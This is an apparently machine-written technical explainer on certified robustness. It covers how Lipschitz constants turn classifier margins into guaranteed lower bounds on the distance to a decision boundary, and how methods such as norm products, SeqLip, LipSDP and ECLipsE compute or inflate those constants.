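# Lipschitz lower bounds on the distance to a neural network's decision boundary, and where they become loose

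## What is the distance to a decision boundary, and why is it bounded instead of computed?

The distance from an input to a classifier's decision boundary is the size of the smallest change to the input that brings the classifier to the point of switching its answer. Researchers use it to measure robustness because, when the distance is large, no small disturbance can alter the prediction, whether it comes from sensor noise or a deliberate attack. Computing the distance exactly takes far too long for most neural networks in use. A faster method is to find the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the network's scores can change as the input moves, and use it to calculate how far the input must move before the answer could switch. This gives a lower bound on the distance, which can be close to the true value or far below it.

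### Scores, margins and the boundary

A classifier computes a score for each class in a fixed list and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin against a rival class is the predicted class's score minus the rival's. If an image network gives 7.1 to "cat", 5.6 to "dog" and 0.2 to "truck", it predicts "cat", with a margin of 1.5 against "dog" and 6.9 against "truck". When no rival is named, "the margin" means the margin against the runner-up, here "dog".

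The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top two scores are equal. With two classes, it is typically a surface with one dimension fewer than the input space, as *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) notes for networks with smooth activation functions. A margin alone doesn't measure the distance to that surface, because multiplying every score by ten makes the margin ten times larger without moving the boundary.

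Interest in the distance comes from adversarial examples, inputs that differ from ordinary ones so slightly that a person may not notice, but enough to change the classifier's answer. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with controlled Lipschitz constants, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) trace the discovery to two independent groups. Biggio and colleagues posed evading a classifier as a minimisation problem, and Szegedy and colleagues found the same fragility in deep image networks and named the phenomenon. The true distance is the length of the smallest change to an input that reaches the decision boundary. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) call it the minimum adversarial distortion and define it as the smallest change that turns a given input into an adversarial example. The definitions differ only in that an adversarial example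 must lie just past the boundary rather than on it.

"Length" depends on the norm, so a distance means very little unless its norm is stated. The change can be written as a list of numbers δ, one for each coordinate of the input. The l1 norm adds up their absolute values, the l2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the l-infinity norm is the largest absolute value. For δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0), the three norms are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. The gap widens with the number of coordinates. For example, a change of 0.1 to each of the 784 pixels of a small digit image has an l1 norm of 78.4, an l2 norm of 2.8 and an l-infinity norm of 0.1.

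### What attacks and proofs can establish

An attack is an algorithm that searches for an adversarial example, often by following the gradient of the scores with respect to the input. If it finds one, the size of the change to the input is the attack distance. The true distance cannot be larger, because it is the size of the smallest change that produces an adversarial example.

A guaranteed bound approaches from below. It is a number together with a proof that no smaller change alters the prediction. Zero is always a valid bound and a useless one, so the effort goes into proving something larger. With invented numbers, the three quantities line up like this:

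```
0        0.10               0.25               0.40
|---------|------------------|------------------|------->  size of change
      guaranteed            true              attack
        bound             distance           distance
```

Someone who has only the bound and the attack knows that the true distance lies between 0.10 and 0.40, and nothing more.

Some published scores are estimates that approximate a bound without proof that they lie below the true distance, so they may fall on either side of it. The best known is CLEVER, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* introduced. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), by several of the same researchers, describes CLEVER as an estimate of the lower bound without a certificate.

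### Why attack distances are not enough

In the CLEVER paper, Weng and colleagues objected that the field's measurements of robustness depended on the strength of the attack used. Researchers ran an attack and reported how often it succeeded or how large a change it needed. If a model's true distance is 0.1 but the only attack tried needs a change of 0.4, the model looks four times as robust as it is. Weng and colleagues therefore wanted a measure that depends only on the network.

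Later work supported this complaint. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran a stronger set of attacks on more than 50 models from recently published papers. In all cases but one, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10%. The boundary-volume paper's experiments show one way an attack can fail. The fast gradient sign method relies on the gradient at the input, and far from the boundary the gradients were so small that the method measured the distance poorly.

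Attacks have improved, and so has the practice of combining them. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 attack implementations on image classifiers under a common query budget. Only a few attacks beat the rest, different implementations of the same attack gave inconsistent results, and the code of some attacks contained a total of five programming errors. For each image, the benchmark uses as its reference the smallest distance that any attack found. This is a good empirical substitute for the true minimum distance, but it is still an attack distance, and nobody knows how much smaller the true minimum is.

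### Why exact computation is hard

For a linear classifier, the distance has a closed form. With two classes and a score difference of w·x + α, where w is a list of weights and α is a constant, the l2 distance is |w·x + α| / ‖w‖₂. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) states this formula as a lemma. If w = (3, 4) and the score difference is 10, the distance is 10/5 = 2.

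Neural networks alternate such linear steps with a nonlinear function, commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each ReLU is therefore either on or off. For any fixed pattern of on and off states, the network is linear, so a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve efficiently, can determine whether an adversarial example exists among the inputs that produce that pattern. The difficulty is that n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

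In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) described a solver that avoids much of the enumeration by postponing the on-or-off guesses as long as it can and discarding many of the units along the way. They used it to prove properties of prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. Such a solver determines whether any change up to a given size alters the prediction. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) used these answers to find the distance, starting with an interval from zero to an attack distance and narrowing it around the true value. If each answer halves the interval, nine answers shrink it from 0.4 to less than 0.001. Each answer takes a lot of computation, though. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that Reluplex can take several hours to find the distance for a single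 input on a network with 300 neurons.

The slowness has a theoretical reason. Katz and colleagues argued that the yes-or-no question is NP-complete for ReLU networks. This means that a computer can quickly check a suitable proof that an adversarial example exists, but a fast method for finding one in every network would yield fast methods for every other problem with such checkable proofs. Most computer scientists think that is impossible. To argue that the question is this hard, Katz and colleagues encoded a logical formula as a network, so that finding an input with the required output amounts to finding true-or-false values that satisfy the formula.

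In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) found and repaired flaws in both halves of the proof. One component was meant to force each input to be (nearly) 0 or 1, but it allowed every value in between. Their replacement uses two ReLUs to compute |x − 1/2| − 1/2, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. It becomes solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit.

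Approximating the distance is also hard. In the paper on fast certified bounds, Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee for every ReLU network a lower bound on the l1 distance that is within a factor of about ln n of the true distance, where n is the number of neurons. At 10,000 neurons that factor is roughly 9. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) showed that, under a standard assumption, the naive verification method of enumerating all the linear pieces is essentially optimal in the worst case, even though its running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

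Exact computation can remain hard even after a little noise destroys any rare coincidences among the weights. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) adds independent random noise to every weight and proves, again under a standard assumption, that no exact method can be fast on average over the noise for every starting network.

These results all concern the worst case, and Soltanalian explicitly makes no claim that typical trained networks are hard. In practice the difficulty varies a lot. According to the convex-relaxation paper, exact verification by mixed-integer programming (an optimisation method that represents each ReLU's state as a 0-or-1 variable) is fast on networks trained with one certification method and much slower on normally trained ones.

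### The Lipschitz constant and the tightness ratio

A lower bound on the distance requires a guarantee that holds for every input in a neighbourhood, and a limit on the function's rate of change provides one. The Lipschitz constant of a function g over a region is the largest value of |g(x) − g(y)| / ‖x − y‖ for any two different points x and y in it. It is global if the region is the whole input space and local if the region is a ball around one input. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) note in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that, for a differentiable function on a convex region, the constant in the l2 norm equals the largest length of the gradient. With a single input variable, this is the steepest slope.

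The one-dimensional margin g(x) = 2 − x − 9·max(0, x − 5) equals 2 at the input x = 0. It falls with slope −1 until x = 5 and with slope −10 after that. It reaches zero at x = 2, so the true distance from the input to the boundary is 2. The global Lipschitz constant is 10, and a margin that loses at most 10 per unit of movement cannot drop from 2 to 0 in less than 2/10 = 0.2 units. This bound is correct but loose, because the constant reflects the steep slope beyond the boundary. On a ball of radius 3 around the input, the local constant is 1, and the bound is 2/1 = 2, which is exactly the true distance. A ball of radius 6 includes the bend at x = 5, so the constant is 10 again and the bound returns to 0.2.

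The tightness ratio measures this loss by dividing the bound or estimate by the true distance. In the example, it is 0.1 for the global constant and 1 for the local constant on the smaller ball. The ratio never exceeds 1 for a guaranteed bound, but it can for an estimate. Weng and colleagues state their hardness theorem with the inverse ratio, so a factor of 9 in the theorem corresponds to a tightness ratio of about 0.11. That figure limits what an algorithm can guarantee for all networks, and bounds on particular networks can be tighter. Even so, on small digit classifiers, *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) found that the best certified l-infinity bound was less than half the true distance. For larger networks, the true distance is usually unavailable. Dividing by an attack distance instead never makes a guaranteed bound look tighter than it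 is, and it can make the bound look looser.

Froese and colleagues show that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is also NP-hard for ReLU networks, even with one hidden layer. However, an upper bound on the constant is enough, because dividing the margin by too large a constant gives a smaller distance that is still a valid lower bound. Dividing by an underestimate can give a distance larger than the true one, so the result is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

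### Robustness and certifiability

A network is robust at an input if the true distance is large, and certifiable there if a computation on the network can prove that the distance is large. Brau and colleagues argue that the two properties are logically independent. A network trained with aggressive data augmentation may be very hard to fool, yet there may be no way to prove it. Conversely, the closed-form expression gives a linear classifier's distance exactly, but that distance is tiny if the classifier's margins are small. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked inputs, can raise robustness but does not certify it, while a verifier certifies a finished network without making it more robust.

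A guaranteed bound can be small because the boundary is close to the input or because the proof is loose, and we can't tell which from the bound alone. Sometimes we can tell by running an attack. If the bound is 0.10 and an attack succeeds with a change of 0.12, the boundary really is close. If the best attack needs a change of 2.0, the cause is still unclear, because the attack may be weak too.

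Even a large certified distance guarantees only that the prediction is stable, so the prediction can still be wrong. If a network mislabels an image and the certified distance is 0.10, it gives the same wrong label to every image within 0.10 of the original.

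## How does a Lipschitz constant turn a margin into a guaranteed distance?

In the earlier one-dimensional example, dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant gave a distance within which the prediction could not change. In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) turned this argument into a theorem for classifiers with any number of classes. They also computed the bound for two kinds of classifier, and the results already showed how loose it can be.

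### The theorem and its proof

Let c be the class that a classifier predicts at an input x₀, and let g_j(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x) be the margin against a rival class j. The cross-Lipschitz constant L_j is the Lipschitz constant of this difference between two scores. The theorem guarantees that the prediction cannot change within a distance of

```
min over rivals j of   g_j(x₀) / L_j
```

For a differentiable classifier, L_j is the largest norm of the gradient of g_j in the region, measured in the dual of the input norm. If input changes are measured in the lp norm, the gradient is measured in the lq norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The l2 norm is its own dual, while l1 and l-infinity are duals of each other. To see why, suppose that every pixel may change by up to 0.1, which is an l-infinity limit. The most harmful change moves each pixel by the full 0.1 in the direction that lowers the margin, so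 the margin falls by 0.1 times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which is the gradient's l1 norm.

The proof takes any rival j and any change δ, and follows the straight line from x₀ to x₀ + δ. By the mean value theorem, some point z on that line satisfies

```
g_j(x₀ + δ) − g_j(x₀) = ∇g_j(z) · δ
```

where ∇g_j(z) is the gradient at z. Hölder's inequality limits the product on the right: its absolute value is at most ‖∇g_j(z)‖_q times ‖δ‖_p. Since the gradient's norm never exceeds L_j,

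```
g_j(x₀ + δ) ≥ g_j(x₀) − L_j ‖δ‖_p
```

The right-hand side is positive as long as ‖δ‖_p is less than g_j(x₀)/L_j. If ‖δ‖_p is less than the smallest of these quotients, class c still has the highest score. A change of exactly that length can produce a tie, which puts the input on the decision boundary but not past it.

Weng and colleagues later gave a shorter proof that skips the first two steps and starts from the Lipschitz inequality. It works for any valid L_j, however it is obtained. Obtaining L_j from gradients still requires a result linking the two, which the mean value theorem and Hölder's inequality provide.

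Unlike raw margins, the quotients g_j(x₀)/L_j don't change when all the scores grow tenfold.

A class other than the runner-up can determine the bound. In the earlier example, the margin was 1.5 against "dog" and 6.9 against "truck". If the cross-Lipschitz constants are 3 and 23, dividing each margin by its constant gives 0.5 and 0.3. The bound is the smaller value, 0.3, which comes from "truck", the class with the lowest score.

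Weng and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a double cone. On a graph of the margin against a one-dimensional input, two lines with slopes L and −L pass through the point for x₀, and the margin has to stay between them. The lower line gives the worst case, and the guaranteed bound is the distance at which it reaches zero. In this sketch with invented numbers, the solid line is the edge of the cone and the dots are the actual margin:

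```
margin
  2 |o
    | \  .
    |  \    .
    |   \      .
  0 +----\--------.------>  size of change
        0.5      1.5
```

The margin starts at 2 and L is 4, so the bound is 0.5, although the margin really reaches zero at 1.5.

### A linear example

For example, a classifier with two classes and two input coordinates might have the margin g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b, with b chosen so that g(x₀) = 2. The gradient of g is (3, 4) everywhere, so its Lipschitz constants are easy to calculate.

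| Norm of the change | Dual norm of (3, 4) | Guaranteed bound | A change of that size that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 4 | 2/4 = 0.5 | (0, −0.5) |
| l2 | 5 | 2/5 = 0.4 | (−0.24, −0.32) |
| l-infinity | 7 | 2/7 ≈ 0.286 | (−0.286, −0.286) |

Each change in the last column lowers the margin by 2 (up to rounding), so all three bounds equal the true distance. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that this equality holds for every linear classifier, including those with many classes.

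The table also shows that a mismatched norm can give a false bound. Dividing the margin by the gradient's l2 norm gives 0.4, which is too large to be a lower bound on the true l-infinity distance of 0.286.

### Why a local constant needs a cap

Nothing in the proof requires a constant that holds over the whole input space. It only uses gradients on the line from x₀ to x₀ + δ, and if δ is no longer than R, that line stays inside the ball of radius R around x₀. Writing L_j(R) for the cross-Lipschitz constant on that ball, the local version of the bound is

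```
min( min over rivals j of  g_j(x₀) / L_j(R),   R )
```

The bound is capped at R because L_j(R) constrains the function only inside the ball. Consider the one-dimensional margin g(x) = 2 − x − 9·max(0, x − 1) at x₀ = 0. It falls with slope −1 until x = 1 and with slope −10 afterwards, so it reaches zero at 1.1. On a ball of radius 1, the local constant is 1 and the quotient is 2, which is nearly twice the true distance and so invalid as a lower bound. The cap reduces the bound to 1, which is valid and has a tightness ratio of 0.91.

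As the ball grows, the cap rises, but the Lipschitz constant either stays the same or increases. In the example, any ball with a radius above 1 includes the steep part, and the bound drops to 0.2. Hein and Andriushchenko therefore use a binary search to look for the radius that gives the largest bound. Every radius gives a valid bound, so if the search stops early, the guarantee is smaller than necessary but still valid.

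With the best choice of radius, the local bound is at least as large as the global one. If the global constants give a bound of r, the local constants on the ball of radius r are no larger, so each margin divided by its local constant is at least r. The local bound is capped at the ball's radius, so for this ball it is also r.

Both one-dimensional examples show that the local bound can be much better than the global one. Hein and Andriushchenko expect this for an ideal robust classifier too, because its scores are nearly constant over large regions and the sharp transitions between classes determine the global constant. If a margin stays at 2 for the first 1.8 units and then falls to zero over the next 0.2, the global bound is 0.2. On a ball of radius 1.8, the margin doesn't change, so the quotient is unlimited and the radius caps the local bound at 1.8.

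If inputs must stay within a certain range, such as images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, we only need the maximum gradient over the part of the ball that contains valid inputs. This may lower the constant and so raise the bound. The guarantee then applies only to changes that produce a valid input.

### Networks with ReLUs

Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem assumes that every score has a continuous gradient. A ReLU network's scores don't, because they have kinks wherever a unit switches on or off, and the slope at a kink depends on the direction of movement.

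Weng and colleagues extended the guarantee using one-sided directional derivatives, which exist even at kinks. The directional derivative of a function h at x in the direction d is the limit of (h(x + td) − h(x))/t as t shrinks to zero from above. For example, h(x) = |x| has no gradient at x = 0, but its directional derivative there is 1 whether the input moves left or right. The Lipschitz constant is then the largest directional derivative over all points in the region and all directions of length 1.

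The proof again uses the straight line between two inputs. A ReLU network has a finite number of on-or-off patterns, so the line crosses a finite number of kinks. Between neighbouring kinks, the function is smooth and changes by at most L times the length of that stretch. Adding these bounds shows that the function's total change is at most L times the length of the whole line, and the rest of the theorem's proof is unchanged.

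For a ReLU network, the Lipschitz constant on a ball is the largest dual norm among the gradients of the linear pieces that occupy some volume of the ball. A single steep piece is enough to raise it, however small.

### One constant for the whole score vector

Cross-Lipschitz constants require a separate calculation for each pair of classes. Many methods instead produce a single constant L for the vector F of all class scores, which guarantees that ‖F(x) − F(y)‖_p is at most L‖x − y‖_p. This also gives a distance, but a margin can change faster than the score vector does.

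Let Δ be the change in the score list when the input changes by δ. The margin against j changes by Δ_c − Δ_j, which is the dot product of Δ with a list that has 1 in position c, −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. The lq norm of that list is 2^(1/q). By Hölder's inequality, the margin changes by at most 2^(1/q) · L · ‖δ‖_p, so the guaranteed bound is

```
margin / (L · 2^(1/q))
```

Brau and colleagues use this form as the central theorem of their tutorial. The denominator is the same for every rival class, so here the runner-up class always determines the bound. In l2 the extra factor is √2, because one score can rise while the other falls. A network with L = 1 can therefore lose margin at a rate of up to √2, and leaving out the factor can overstate the guaranteed distance by 41%. The factor is 2 in l-infinity and 1 in l1. It doesn't arise if a two-class network outputs the difference between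 its scores directly and L is the Lipschitz constant of that output.

The bound from a single Lipschitz constant L for the whole score list is never larger than the one from cross-Lipschitz constants, and it can be far smaller. For example, the scores f_c = 100x₁ + x₂ and f_j = 100x₁ − x₂ differ by 2x₂, so their cross-Lipschitz constant in l2 is 2, and a margin of 2 gives a bound of 1, which is exact. The whole score list has L = 100√2, so the bound is only 2/(√2·L) = 2/200 = 0.01. All of the loss comes from the term 100x₁, which doesn't affect the prediction because both scores share it.

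Bounding each score separately has the same weakness. Hein and Andriushchenko note that two scores with small Lipschitz constants must have a small cross-Lipschitz constant, but that the reverse is not true.

### When the bound equals the true distance

With two classes and a global constant, the tightness ratio has a simple meaning. Let d be the true distance. The margin falls from g(x₀) to zero along the shortest path to the boundary, so its average rate of fall is g(x₀)/d. Dividing the guaranteed bound g(x₀)/L by d gives

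```
tightness ratio = (average rate of fall along the shortest path) / L
```

The bound is exact only if the margin falls at the maximum rate along the whole straight path from the input to the nearest boundary point. In l2, this means the margin's gradient has length L at almost every point on the path and points back toward the input. A linear margin meets this condition everywhere. If the margin falls quickly at first and then levels off, or if L comes from a steep region that the path never enters, the bound is smaller than the true distance. The same holds with several classes if the rival class that determines the bound is the one that ties with the predicted class at the nearest boundary point.

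Brau and colleagues note that the gradient of an input's l2 distance from the boundary has length exactly 1 almost everywhere. The exceptions include inputs with two equally near boundary points in different directions, where the distance function has a ridge. If a two-class margin equals this distance on the predicted side, its Lipschitz constant is 1 and the bound is exact at every input. In the linear example, dividing g by 5 produces such a margin because the gradient becomes (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1.

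A margin whose gradient length never exceeds 1 also gives a valid bound, but only a lower bound, because the margin grows more slowly than the distance wherever its gradient is shorter than 1. If the margin falls at an average rate of 0.5 along the shortest path to the boundary, an input at a true distance of 2 has a margin of 1, so its guaranteed distance is only 1. Some researchers therefore train networks to keep the gradient length close to 1.

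### Hein and Andriushchenko's computed bounds

To use the theorem, Hein and Andriushchenko needed an upper bound on the largest gradient in a ball. They derived one in the l2 norm for two kinds of classifier and tested both on MNIST, a set of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits.

Hein and Andriushchenko's first kind of classifier was a kernel method, which scores an input by its similarity to each training example. They measured similarity with the Gaussian kernel, which falls off smoothly with distance. The squared length of a margin's gradient is then a sum over all pairs of training examples, and they bounded each term separately over the ball. Different terms can reach their largest values at different points, so the total may be much larger than the squared gradient length at any single point. They call the bound "not very tight". It also took so much computation that they evaluated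 it only for the best setting of each method.

| Kernel method on MNIST | Test error | Average attack distance (l2) | Average guaranteed bound (l2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularizer | 2.23% | 2.39 | 0.037 |
| Standard regularizer | 1.48% | 1.91 | 0.058 |
| Cross-Lipschitz regularizer | 1.44% | 3.12 | 0.045 |

The average bounds are between 33 and 69 times smaller than the average attack distances. Some of that gap may be due to the attack, which relied on a linear approximation of the classifier and may have missed smaller changes. The cross-Lipschitz model has the largest attack distance, but the model with the standard regularizer has the largest guaranteed bound.

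The second kind of classifier was a neural network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. It used softplus, log(1 + e^(10z))/10, a smooth approximation of ReLU whose slope rises from 0 to 1. The squared length of a margin's gradient is a sum over pairs of hidden units, and each term is a fixed product of weights times the slopes of the two units. In a ball of radius R centred at x₀, the input to a unit with weights u stays between u·x₀ − R‖u‖₂ and u·x₀ + R‖u‖₂. With u·x₀ = 0.3, ‖u‖₂ = 2 and R = 0.1, the input ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, and the slope lies between 0.73 and 0.99. The upper bound on the sum uses the largest slopes in terms with a positive weight product and the smallest slopes in terms with a negative one.

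They compared this local bound with a global one. The global bound is the largest factor by which the first layer can stretch an input, multiplied by the length of the difference between the two classes' output weights. The table gives the global guarantee as a fraction of the local guarantee, averaged over test images. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Training method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
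|---|---|---|
| No regularizer | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Dropout (switching off random units during training) | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Weight decay (penalising large weights) | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Cross-Lipschitz regularizer | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The local guarantee was larger in every case, by a factor of up to about eight. The size of the improvement depends heavily on how the network was trained. On MNIST, using the global constant instead of the local one reduces the guarantee by less than a third for the unregularized network, but by almost four-fifths for the cross-Lipschitz network. Comparing the two by their global bounds would therefore underrate the cross-Lipschitz network.

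Hein and Andriushchenko derived a training penalty, the cross-Lipschitz regularizer, from the theorem. It sums the squared l2 norm of ∇f_l − ∇f_m over all pairs of classes and all training inputs. The usual classification loss pushes margins up, and the penalty keeps down the rate at which they change with the input. Because the penalty only includes gradients at the training points, a low value guarantees nothing about the balls around them. The guarantee still has to come from the bound on the trained classifier.

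On MNIST, the penalty improved both the guaranteed bounds and the attack distances of the neural networks, with similar or better test error. For one image of a "1", the attack needed an l2 change of 2.6 to alter the prediction of the cross-Lipschitz network, compared with 1.2 for weight decay and 1.1 for dropout. The image changed by 2.6 looked like a cross between a 1 and an 8, so it is unclear whether a classifier should resist a change of that size. On CIFAR-10, the guaranteed bounds were not significantly better, which Hein and Andriushchenko thought might be due to the simple network's poor accuracy.

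They could in principle have applied the same technique to more layers, but almost every path through the network needs separate treatment, and the computation grows rapidly. In 2017 they listed tight lower bounds for deep networks as a major open problem.

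## How is a guaranteed Lipschitz constant computed, and what inflates it?

Hein and Andriushchenko could bound the gradients of networks with one hidden layer. Researchers have since developed methods for deeper networks. These range from one multiplication per layer to a search through the on-or-off patterns of the ReLUs. Each method returns an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, and if that bound is too large by some factor, the guaranteed distance shrinks by the same factor.

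A network with one input and two ReLUs is small enough to compare several methods by hand:

```
g(x) = ReLU(3x) − ReLU(x)
```

Both ReLUs are off when x is negative and on when x is positive. The slope of g is therefore either 0 or 3 − 1 = 2, and its true Lipschitz constant is 2.

### Multiplying the layers

If one function stretches distances by a factor of at most 3 and the next by at most 4, the two in sequence stretch them by a factor of at most 12. The norm-product bound extends this to a whole network by multiplying the Lipschitz constants of all its layers. ReLU has a constant of 1. A linear layer's constant is the norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. This norm is the largest row sum of absolute weights in l-infinity, the largest column sum of absolute weights in l1, and the largest singular value in l2.

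Row and column sums are easy to compute. For the l2 norm, programmers usually use power iteration, which multiplies a random vector by the matrix and its transpose in turn, rescaling it to length 1 each time. According to Luo and colleagues, each step multiplies the error by the ratio of the second-largest singular value to the largest. If that ratio is 0.9, fifty steps reduce the error to about 0.5% of its initial size. But power iteration approaches the norm from below, because the matrix can't stretch a vector of length 1 to a length greater than the norm. If it stops early, the result is only an estimate, and a distance computed from it has no guarantee. A full singular value decomposition avoids this problem, but its running time grows with the cube of the layer's width.

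Loose constants for individual components also inflate the bound. Luo and colleagues point out that some earlier work used a constant of 1 for the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, although its slope never exceeds 1/4. In a network with ten sigmoid layers, this would inflate the norm product by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, can also loosen the bound. The usual bound for such a block is 1 plus the layer's constant. If the layer computes −x/2, the block computes x − x/2 = x/2, which has a constant of 0.5, but the bound is 1.5.

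For g, the weights into the two ReLUs are (3, 1), with l2 norm √10, and the weights out of them are (1, −1), with l2 norm √2. The product of these norms is √20 ≈ 4.47, more than twice the true Lipschitz constant.

The norm product is exact only if the ReLUs carry the direction that one layer stretches most into the direction that the next layer stretches most. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the bound is generally exact for a single square weight matrix followed by an activation function. With a second matrix it can be loose, even without activation functions. For example, if the first layer multiplies two coordinates by 10 and 1 and the second multiplies them by 0.1 and 1, the two layers together leave every input unchanged. Their combined Lipschitz constant is therefore 1, but their norm product is 10.

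Each additional layer can multiply the overestimate further. Kuang and colleagues cite published experiments from 2018 and 2019 in which the norm product was too large by factors of 10² to more than 10²⁰. At the upper end, the guaranteed distance is too small to be useful for any realistic margin.

### Functions that force a large norm product

For some functions, no choice of weights makes the norm product tight. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) give the example of |x| in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*. The Lipschitz constant of |x| is 1, and a network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The l-infinity norm of the first layer is 1 and that of the second is 2, so the norm product is 2. Huster and colleagues prove that no ReLU network that computes |x| has a smaller l-infinity norm product.

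Their proof adds up the sizes of all the changes in a function's slope along a line, plus the absolute slopes at the far left and far right. A straight line with slope 1 has a total of 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. A ReLU never increases this total, and a linear layer multiplies it by no more than the layer's norm, so a network with norm product k has a total of at most 2k. For |x|, the slope changes by 2, from −1 to 1, so the total is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 and k must be at least 2.

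The gap widens for functions with more bends. A zigzag line with nine corners and slopes that alternate between 1 and −1 has a total of 18 + 2 = 20. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, but its norm product is at least 10. A sine wave has infinitely many bends, so no finite norm product is enough to approximate it closely everywhere.

The proof holds for l-infinity. Huster and colleagues extend the limit to l2 using the false claim that a matrix's l2 norm never exceeds its l-infinity norm. A single column of four ones, for example, has an l2 norm of 2 and an l-infinity norm of 1. The limit does hold in l2 for networks with one hidden layer, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, but their argument doesn't establish it for deeper networks.

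### Bounding two layers together

One remedy is to bound two neighbouring weight matrices W₁ and W₂ together. For a fixed pattern of the ReLUs between them, the two layers act as one matrix, W₂·diag(s)·W₁, where s has a 1 for each ReLU that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The paired-layer bound is the largest norm of this matrix over all patterns s. For |x|, the four patterns give slopes of 0, 1, −1 and 0, so the bound is 1, which is exact. For g, the patterns give slopes of 0, 3, −1 and 2, so the bound is 3.

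The maximum includes activation patterns that no input can produce. The function ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1) has slope 1 when x is below −1 or above 1, and slope 0 in between. Its two ReLUs are never on together, but the paired-layer bound includes the pattern where both are on, so it gives 2 instead of 1. Huster and colleagues show that the bound can still become arbitrarily loose for functions that oscillate.

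SeqLip (Virmaux and Scaman, 2018) applies a similar idea in l2 to each pair of neighbouring layers in a deep network. It compares the direction in which the first layer's output is longest with the direction that the second layer stretches most, and finds how well the two can line up when the activation function multiplies each coordinate by a slope between 0 and 1. For g, this also gives 3.

Luo and colleagues report that in wide networks, if the two directions were random and independent, their best alignment would approach 1/π ≈ 0.32, so a network with five weight layers would have a bound about π⁴ ≈ 97 times smaller than the norm product. But the directions in trained networks are not independent, and SeqLip's formula must also account for each matrix's second-largest singular value. If that value is a tenth of the largest in both layers, an alignment of 1/π lowers the bound only to 0.54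 of the norm product. If it is half of the largest, the formula gives no improvement.

### Semidefinite programs

LipSDP (Fazlyab et al., 2019) bounds the Lipschitz constant of all the layers together. It uses the fact that when a ReLU's input changes, its output never changes in the opposite direction or by a larger amount. The same is true of every activation function whose slope stays between 0 and 1.

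In the example, let x now stand for a change in the input of g, and let a and b be the resulting changes in the outputs of the two ReLUs. Their inputs change by 3x and x, so a lies between 0 and 3x, and b lies between 0 and x. This means that a(3x − a) and b(x − b) can't be negative. The output of g changes by a − b, and expanding the brackets confirms that

```
9x² − (a − b)² = (3x − a − b)² + 4b² + 2·a(3x − a) + 6·b(x − b)
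```

No term on the right can be negative, so (a − b)² is at most 9x². Therefore the output changes by at most three times as much as the input, so 3 is a guaranteed Lipschitz constant.

The multipliers 2 and 6 make this proof work. LipSDP searches for the multipliers, one for each neuron, that prove the smallest constant. This search is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which the quadratic expression defined by a matrix, like the one above, must never be negative. For a deep network, the matrix covers all neurons at once, so solving the program becomes very slow as layers are added. A faster version uses one multiplier per layer, which loosens the bound for g from 3 to 1 + √5 ≈ 3.24.

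ECLipsE, from 2024, breaks the large program into a sequence of small ones, one per layer. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, report that its cost grows in proportion to the number of layers. For ReLU networks, it starts with M₀ equal to the identity matrix and computes

```
M_k = Λ_k − ¼ Λ_k W_k (M_{k−1})⁻¹ W_kᵀ Λ_k
```

for each hidden layer k, where W_k is the weight matrix and Λ_k is a diagonal matrix of multipliers. Each M_k defines a way to measure changes in that layer's output so that they are never longer than the changes in the layer before, as measured by M_{k−1}. The final weight matrix then converts the last of these measures into a Lipschitz constant. Because the measures in the middle cancel out, ECLipsE avoids multiplying a worst case for every layer. A variant called ECLipsE-Fast replaces the small programs with formulas, which saves time but loosens the bound.

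### Rescaling, biases and dead neurons

Kuang and colleagues explain several ways in which a network's weights can make its computed constant larger than the true one. One is rescaling. Multiplying a ReLU's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the function the network computes, but it usually changes the norm product. Kuang and colleagues prove that such rescaling can make the norm product of any ReLU network arbitrarily large, so the same classifier can receive very different guarantees.

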